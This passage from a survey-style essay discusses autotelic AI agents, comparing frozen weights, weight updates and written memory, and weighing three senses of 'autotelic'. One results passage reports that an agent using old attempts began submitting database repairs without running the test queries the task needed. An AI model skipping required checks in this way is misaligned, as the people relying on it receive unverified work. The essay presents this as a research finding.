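Exploring before a task helped only the model that had been trained to explore. After exploring, the agent writes a summary of what it found and reads it while working on the task. Training therefore stores the habit of exploring in the weights, while facts about a particular environment go into the context. An agent can keep that habit after its weights are frozen. Larger models may need less of this training. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checklist without it, and its summaries helped a smaller model do better on the tasks.

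The researchers defined what was worth discovering, so the agents did not choose their own goals. But this training addresses a problem Engländer and colleagues found, in which agents ignored useful files they came across.

### Frozen again after training

In most of these systems, self-directed practice is a stage of development. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) explicitly describes the division between this stage and later use. Its agent, which is not a language model, learns to control moving, lifelike patterns in a computer simulation. Its training is autotelic, meaning that it practises on goals it draws itself, such as a direction in which to move a pattern. After training, people set the direction and use the agent to steer patterns through a maze. The agent's successes and failures at this stage don't change its policy.

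The same would apply to a language model that trained like MAGELLAN and was then deployed with frozen weights, however good it had become at choosing goals. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about deployed models in general, whose experience "is simply discarded". It proposes extracting lessons from that experience so that the model keeps improving.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) gives two reasons besides the cost of training to freeze a model's weights at deployment. Updates can make the model forget what it has learned, and each update requires new evaluations and safety checks. The paper's agent has frozen weights and stores lessons from feedback as text. With one model, stored corrections raised first-attempt success from 24.8% to 39.7%.

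### Updating the weights during use

Some researchers train models while the models are working on a task. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes agents that update their weights every five steps within an episode. The update trains the model to predict recent text, which may be its own output, the environment's responses or a summary. Because agents see a lot of repeated text, the update gives less weight to words in phrases that have already appeared. A word in a phrase that has already appeared four times gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, unless a preset minimum is higher.

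Mirtaheri and colleagues, who found that keeping old attempts in context helped a frozen model, also tested weight updates on the same tasks in the same order. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. One version used reinforcement learning, which makes the more successful of several attempts more likely. Another used self-distillation, which trains the model to respond without help as it would after seeing a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. The table shows average success on each new task before the agent practised it.

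| | Code repository | Errands in apps | Simulated laboratory | Database repairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Old attempts in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

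Context helped more than either kind of weight update, and self-distillation made the agent worse at errands. Combining context with reinforcement learning gave the highest average, but its lead over context alone was only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.0 points. The combination also had a higher average than context alone under the three other rules the researchers tried for deciding which attempts to keep.

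With old attempts in context, the agent spent less time looking up information it already had, but it began to skip checks that each new task still needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted repairs without running any test queries. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored these queries.

This study's conditions favoured weight updates. The agent made 16 attempts at each task in every round and received a reliable grade for each one, which a deployed agent seldom gets. Each task appeared only once, so the results don't show whether the agent forgot how to do earlier ones. MAGELLAN's agent, unlike this one, chose its goals and updated its weights from them, but it did so during a training run. A deployed agent that did both would run the full classic loop.

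### Weights and written memory compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that how an agent updates matters as much as where it stores the result, although people often expect weight training to cause forgetting and notes to prevent it. The researchers taught a model with eight billion weights three unrelated subjects in turn (using software tools, financial questions and biology) and kept testing it on all three.

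One method, GEPA, leaves the weights frozen and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE, which keeps an editable playbook, was only slightly more stable. The best result came from a form of weight training that keeps the model close to its previous version while it learns the new subject. It was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

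When the researchers tested the methods on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, those that kept old knowledge stable had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was better at this but was sensitive to errors in its rewards.

Other evidence favours storing notes outside the weights. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark in which external memory did better than weight updates and forgetting grew as interactions became longer. External memory can also avoid forgetting if nothing overwrites it. For example, LMA3's dictionary keeps an entry for every goal, however much the agent practises others.

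That dictionary also shows the main weakness of stored procedures. A sequence that fetches the knife from one drawer would fail if someone moved the knife to another. Weight training can improve abilities that carry over to quite different tasks. Absolute Zero trained only on programming problems, yet one of its models gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that written memory does not improve the model's own abilities.

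But models can have difficulty using knowledge in their weights outside the task and format in which they learned it, according to studies cited in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026). Training can even weaken a general ability. Ye and colleagues found that practice on tasks made their models explore less.

Weights have the advantage in capacity. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave old attempts a fixed amount of space in the context, so once it was full, the program had to drop some or stop adding more. Context's large lead disappeared in the database environment, which had about twice as many tasks as the others. A shortage of space could explain this, but so could differences between the tasks. Files have much more room, but the agent still needs to find the right passage.

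Written memory is much easier to inspect and correct than trained weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which would be hard to locate in the weights. In a file, anyone can look it up, change it or delete it, as the researchers did with single techniques in the island experiment. An adapter makes weight training partly reversible, since removing it restores the original model, but doing so also removes everything else the adapter has learned.

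*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes using both external memory and weight updates. The agent would first test and summarize its experience in external memory, and only patterns it had verified repeatedly would enter the weights. This would keep new lessons easy to correct while they are most likely to be wrong. It would also make the quality of the checks more important. Agent 12 on the island had marked its false belief about jumping as "verified", and if training had moved that belief into the weights, nobody could have fixed it by deleting a line from memory.

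## Is self-chosen activity without learning autotelic?

A frozen model that keeps nothing between attempts can still choose and carry out projects. Whether that makes it autotelic depends on which of three senses of the word people have in mind.

### Three senses of one word

In the first sense, an agent is autotelic if it chooses its own goals. Colas and colleagues, in their survey, apply the word to "any architecture where the agent selects its own goals". An agent may also learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible and how to tell whether it has reached one, but it doesn't have to. Engineers supplied all of this knowledge to the robot arm with the two cubes.

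That sentence doesn't mention learning to reach the goals, but it comes from a passage about systems that train a policy. Colas and colleagues list the choice of goals among the things such a system has to learn "in addition to the goal-conditioned policy". They probably weren't thinking of agents that never learn anything. Calling a frozen model autotelic fits the sentence's wording but extends it to a case the survey doesn't discuss.

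In the second sense, the agent must also learn. The same survey states that agents, like children, "should learn to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* defines autotelicity as the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them using one's own learning signals, such as the rewards that the robot arm calculated for itself. An agent that chose its goals but improved only because a person graded its attempts would therefore not meet this definition.

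The third sense comes from psychology. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied people playing chess, climbing rocks, dancing and performing surgery. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, he originally used "autotelic experiences" for activities people want to do for their own sake, unlike exotelic activities, which they do for a reward. He later called the experience flow. Hagen (2022), in *Experiencing the Autotelic*, quotes his definition of an autotelic activity as one people do "simply because the doing itself is the reward".

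Theories of play contain the same idea. *Is this machine playing?* quotes the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described play as exercising actions "for no other purpose than the pleasure of functioning". In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, Burghardt (2010) gives five criteria for play in animals. Behaviour can meet the second in several ways, including by being autotelic, voluntary or pleasurable.

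None of these definitions requires learning. Burghardt recounts that careful experiments could confirm few of the supposed benefits of play, which many scientists had thought was practice for adulthood. He also describes an adult turtle at the National Zoo in Washington that banged a basketball around its tank for many years. We can call this play without knowing what the turtle learned. Schulz (2025) notes in *Play* that play is clearly rewarding but that its function is still in dispute.

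Learning often accompanies flow, though. People tend to experience flow when a challenge roughly matches their skill, so someone who gets better has to find harder challenges to avoid boredom.

The third sense can exclude agents that fit the second. A pianist who practises scales only to pass an exam learns a lot, but the practice is exotelic. Daedalus is similar, since it sets itself errands to prepare for work that people will assign later. The robot arm is harder to classify because it prefers goals on which it is making progress. That progress could be a benefit separate from the practice, like passing the exam, or part of what makes the practice rewarding. Colas and colleagues take the latter view, describing people as exploring "for the mere purpose of experiencing novelty, surprise or learning progress".

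### How recent work divides

Several papers on language-model agents use the first sense. Nachkov and colleagues, whose agent wrote calculators and leap-year checkers, describe being autotelic as an agent's "ability to choose its own goals". Molinaro and colleagues, who ran the potion game, define autotelicity as "the ability to autonomously define goals". That definition doesn't require learning, so GPT-5 met it even when it stuck to one potion.

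Researchers in reinforcement learning use the second sense. Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) use "autotelic" to describe an agent that "autonomously self-generates and learns to achieve diverse goals". But they apply "self-generates" broadly. In one of their tasks, the agent has to keep the total mass of a simulated pattern at a target value. At the start of each episode, it draws a target between 0 and 200, a penalty per action between 0 and 0.2, and one of 85 sets of rules for the simulation. The researchers fixed all of these ranges in advance.

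Reinforcement-learning researchers require an agent to learn but are less strict about where its goals come from. Language-model agents may invent goals that nobody anticipated, but the researchers who study them often don't ask whether the agents get better at reaching those goals.

*Is this machine playing?* uses the third sense when it describes the island agents' activities as "pursued for their own sake, rather than for a practical result". But its review of earlier research uses something close to the second sense, describing autotelic methods as ones that let agents "generate, select, and practice their own goals".

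Because of these differences, a claim about one group may not hold for the other. Colas and colleagues argue that only autotelic agents can build open-ended repertoires of skills. Their argument relies on learning, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is autotelic only because it chooses what to do.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

The second sense does not specify how much learning it requires. An agent might have to be improving now, or it might be enough that it can improve or has improved in the past.

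Suppose the robot arm has mastered every goal it can reach. It still chooses and reaches goals, but its success rate can't rise any further. If being autotelic required current improvement, the arm would stop being autotelic once it had mastered its goals, even though the definition requires it to work toward that mastery. Colas and colleagues can hardly mean that, so the loss of learning alone doesn't stop an agent from being autotelic.

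Losing the capacity to learn does matter. If one of two copies of this arm had frozen weights, an observer would have trouble telling them apart as long as nothing changed. But if something shifted the arm's perception of a cube, as Colas and colleagues once did on purpose, both copies would start to fail and only the unfrozen one would recover. Only that copy would still be autotelic in the second sense. The copies wouldn't differ in the first or third sense.

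### An expert who will not improve

An elderly chess master may keep playing with no hope of getting better. In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi (2008) describes a real person who may have been in a similar position. Dino, who was 85 and blind from birth, found flow whenever he restored old chairs. He loved getting the tension of the cane right, "especially when it happens at the first try", which suggests that the result was still uncertain each time, despite his experience. Csikszentmihalyi doesn't mention whether Dino was still improving, but this doesn't matter for the third sense.

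Even losing the capacity to learn might not matter for the third sense. If flow depends on a balance between challenge and skill, learning upsets that balance by making old challenges too easy. Someone whose skill stayed constant could in principle go on enjoying the same challenge.

In the second sense, the chess master has lost less than it seems, because she can still get better at some of the goals she sets herself. Her overall standard won't rise, but she can learn a new opening or discover an opponent's habits. A frozen agent without memory can't improve even in this way from one session to the next.

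### A puzzle that is new every day

The closest human counterpart to such an agent is a person with severe amnesia who does the same jigsaw puzzle every day and enjoys it afresh. Some people with amnesia improve through practice they don't remember, but suppose she doesn't get any faster. While she works on the puzzle, she learns which pieces don't fit, but she forgets this by the next morning.

Whether she is autotelic in the second sense depends on how long an improvement has to last. If it has to last overnight, she isn't, because she can no longer carry anything forward. But it would be odd to deny that she does the puzzle for its own sake. She can't be doing it to get better at puzzles, so she may be a purer example of doing something for its own sake than most people are.

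The second sense is therefore best read as requiring that the agent be able to get better at goals it chooses, even when it isn't improving. The third sense doesn't require that ability.

Past learning isn't enough to make an agent autotelic in the second sense, since the frozen copy of the robot arm has plenty of it. But frozen agents differ in how they learned. If someone froze MAGELLAN's agent after training, it would owe many of its skills to goals it had picked, whereas an ordinary language model owes most of its skills to text and tasks that people picked. One could call the frozen MAGELLAN agent formerly autotelic, but not the ordinary language model.

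### Where the agent ends

If a frozen-weight model keeps notes, the model and notes together can learn even though the model alone can't, so whether the self-chosen activity is autotelic depends on whether the agent is the model or the whole system.

In *DeepThought*, Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model by itself can't have its own motives, because its weights are fixed, its context is limited and anything it learns in context is lost when the conversation ends. They accepted that systems combining a model with memory and other components had shown autotelic behaviour. But they found those systems lacking, because their goals came from outside or from random exploration, and because they had no mechanism for directing their attention and couldn't examine their own thinking.

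In the island study, "agent" means the complete system. This definition makes sense because all thirteen Opus agents ran on the same model. If the model were the agent, a single agent would have both reached the top of the Spire and believed that climbing was a dead end.

Philosophers have argued about a similar boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because his notebook does for him what memory does for others.

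Clark and Chalmers claim this for Otto's notebook, but not for every book he could consult, because he always has the notebook with him, finds what he needs in it easily and trusts it without checking. The information is also there because he accepted it at some earlier time, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

The island agents' knowledge file meets these conditions rather well. The agent wrote the file and relies on it, and the program loads it at the start of every session. If anything, Agent 12 relied too heavily on its note about jumping. Daedalus's rules meet the conditions less well. The solver reads all of them, but a larger model wrote them in the main experiment.

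In *The Bounds of Cognition*, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a notebook can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them. The second objection is hard to apply to an agent's notes alone, because it is just as controversial whether a model's weights contain anything with meaning in its own right.

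Robert Rupert objects that notebooks work too differently from human memory for one theory to cover both. Rupert thinks it is simpler to describe Otto as a person using a tool. An agent's notes differ from its weights in a similar way. A note stays as the agent wrote it until someone edits it, while training on one task can improve or worsen the model's performance on others.

Another common worry is that the mind would spread without limit. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, perhaps the telephone directory is too. The less certain condition would help limit this. On the island, it would exclude the file that explained the six commands, because the agents had read and trusted it but hadn't written it.

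Whether a system learns doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate. Clark and Chalmers defend a claim about beliefs and minds, but a system without a mind can also improve through stored experience. The second sense of "autotelic" has long included this kind of learning. Colas and colleagues include older robotic systems that learned by storing controllers with their outcomes, without asking whether the store was part of the robot's mind.

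### Moving the boundary

The boundary also affects who chooses the goals. Agent57 is a program that learned to play 57 Atari video games. At the start of each training episode, a selection mechanism picks a number β that sets how much the program values novelty compared with points in the game:

reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

Agent57's designers don't call β a goal, and they treat the mechanism that selects it as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues suggest treating β as a description of a goal and counting the selection mechanism as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 autotelic without any change to its code.

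This makes it a little too easy to be autotelic, because almost anything will qualify if people can redraw the system's boundary for each question. A factory robot and the manager who assigns its tasks together form a system that chooses its own goals, and a frozen model and the company that trains its successors together form one that learns.

One remedy is to use the same boundary for both questions, so that the system that chooses the goals also learns to reach them. An island agent's model and notes together satisfy this rule. Agent 12 consulted its list of earlier drawings to choose the next one, and agent 9 used its notes to return to the Spire. The frozen model and its developer together don't satisfy it, because the company generally doesn't learn to build better models by pursuing the projects that its models choose when left alone.

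A wider boundary helps less with the third sense. If doing something for its own sake requires enjoyment, some part of the system has to enjoy it, and a text file is unlikely to be that part.

### Whose curiosity is it?

The island agents' persona file described them as curious. Nachkov and colleagues also encouraged their agent to be curious in its system prompt, and they call this programmed curiosity. One could object that such an agent climbs the Spire only to comply with an assignment.

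But the agents came up with towers, juggling and drawings of butterflies themselves, since the persona file didn't mention them. That leaves a lot to the agent by the standards of earlier autotelic research, in which engineers chose the robot arm's kinds of goal. Children don't choose to be curious either, and Colas and colleagues attribute the way people discover skills to evolution.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* treats outside influence as compatible with an agent having its own goals. It argues that an agent that ignored everyone else's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous, and proposes agents whose choice of goals people can influence by teaching. It also describes how children adopt what adults tell them, first by talking aloud to themselves and later in silent inner speech. A goal that someone else suggested can therefore become the child's own.

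An instruction may affect a language model more directly than a suggestion affects a child, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The prompt could give the agent its reason for each action as well as a general inclination. Nachkov and colleagues write that the implementation or the system prompt always constrains an open-ended agent's goals, and they aim only for an agent that appears to choose its goals.

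Removing the prompt only partly tests where an agent's goals come from. The island agents' activities were about as varied without the persona file, but the program still encouraged them to carry on, and nobody can remove what the model learned in training. Nobody else picked the agents' goals, which is enough to make the goals their own under the first sense of "autotelic", and the second sense adds no requirement about where goals come from.

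### What behaviour can show

The third sense is harder to test because it concerns motives. In an example from Csikszentmihalyi that Hagen also quotes, playing the stock market to make money is not an autotelic experience, but playing it to prove one's skill at forecasting is, even if the profit is the same. In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi also points to differences in attention. Competition improves the experience as long as players concentrate on the activity, but it becomes a distraction if they are mainly concerned with beating an opponent or impressing an audience.

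Burghardt had a similar problem with turtles and fish. He left pleasure and fun out of his summary definition of play because they may be hard to detect in animals that seem unlike us. He defines play there as repeated behaviour that isn't fully functional in its context and that an animal begins voluntarily in a relaxed or low-stress setting.

These criteria are less informative on the island than in a zoo. Animals have to find food and avoid danger, so behaviour that doesn't help them survive stands out. The island agents had no such needs, so nothing they did, including moving at random, helped them survive. They were also never hungry or threatened, so they met the requirement of a relaxed setting by default. Burghardt's requirement that the behaviour recur without becoming rigid is a better test because an agent can fail it, as GPT-5 would have in the potion game.

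In *Play Behavior*, Pellis and Pellis warn that people are more likely to call an animal's autotelic behaviour play if the animal resembles them. Language models are an extreme case because they describe what they are doing in fluent English, which they learned from human writing. Pellis and Pellis also mention that some researchers took the play of young rats for immature aggression until evidence from the brain showed that play and aggression involve different mechanisms. *Is this machine playing?* offers no comparable evidence from inside the models and describes its account as behavioural.

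Behaviour can still rule out some motives. For example, Agent 1 gained nothing lasting on the island by walking through the scattered blocks. But it may have been acting out the curious character in its prompt, or imitating the way people in stories say goodbye to places. An experimenter can remove a prompt or a reward to test whether the activity depends on it. If the activity continues, it doesn't depend on what was removed, but this doesn't establish that the agent finds the activity rewarding in itself.

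### Verdicts on the agents so far

The table applies the three senses to the main kinds of agent. In the third column, the whole system counts as the agent. "Open" in the last column means the design doesn't rule out activity for its own sake, but the behaviour doesn't establish it.

| Agent | Chooses its own goals? | Can learn to reach them? | Acts for the sake of the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
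| Robot arm in training | Yes, from kinds of goal that engineers defined | Yes. Practice changes its policy | Open. Progress may or may not count as a further benefit |
| MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero in training | Yes. MAGELLAN's agent picks from a list; Absolute Zero's model invents problems | Yes. Practice changes the model's weights | Open, for the same reason as the arm |
| Cvjetko and colleagues' agent after training | No. People set the direction | No. Its policy stays fixed | No. It carries out people's commands |
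| LMA3 | Yes. A frozen model invents goals for it | Yes. It adds to and improves its dictionary of action sequences | Open. Its goals serve no assigned task, but its behaviour says little about motives |
| Frozen model, context cleared after each attempt | Yes. Nobody else picks them | No. It keeps nothing | Open. No later attempt benefits, but it may be following its prompt |
| Frozen model within one session | Yes. In the potion game, it had six to choose from | Sometimes, until the session ends. Gemini learned nearly all the recipes; GPT-5 usually learned one | Open. It may take filling flasks as its task |
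| Qwen agent with a notes file | Yes, though it mostly chose stock exercises | Not shown. Notes affected its choices, but nobody measured improvement | Doubtful. Its routine required it to propose and solve a task |
| Island agents | Yes. They had no assigned task | Probably. Notes helped with assigned goals, but the evidence on self-chosen ones is anecdotal | Open. They showed signs of play, but their motives are unknown |
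| Voyager | Partly. It proposes tasks within an aim that researchers set | Yes. It stores programs that work and reuses them | No. The tasks serve the researchers' aim |
| Daedalus and Preping | Partly. They invent tasks, but designers chose the purpose | Yes. They store lessons that improve later performance | No. They practise for work that people will assign |
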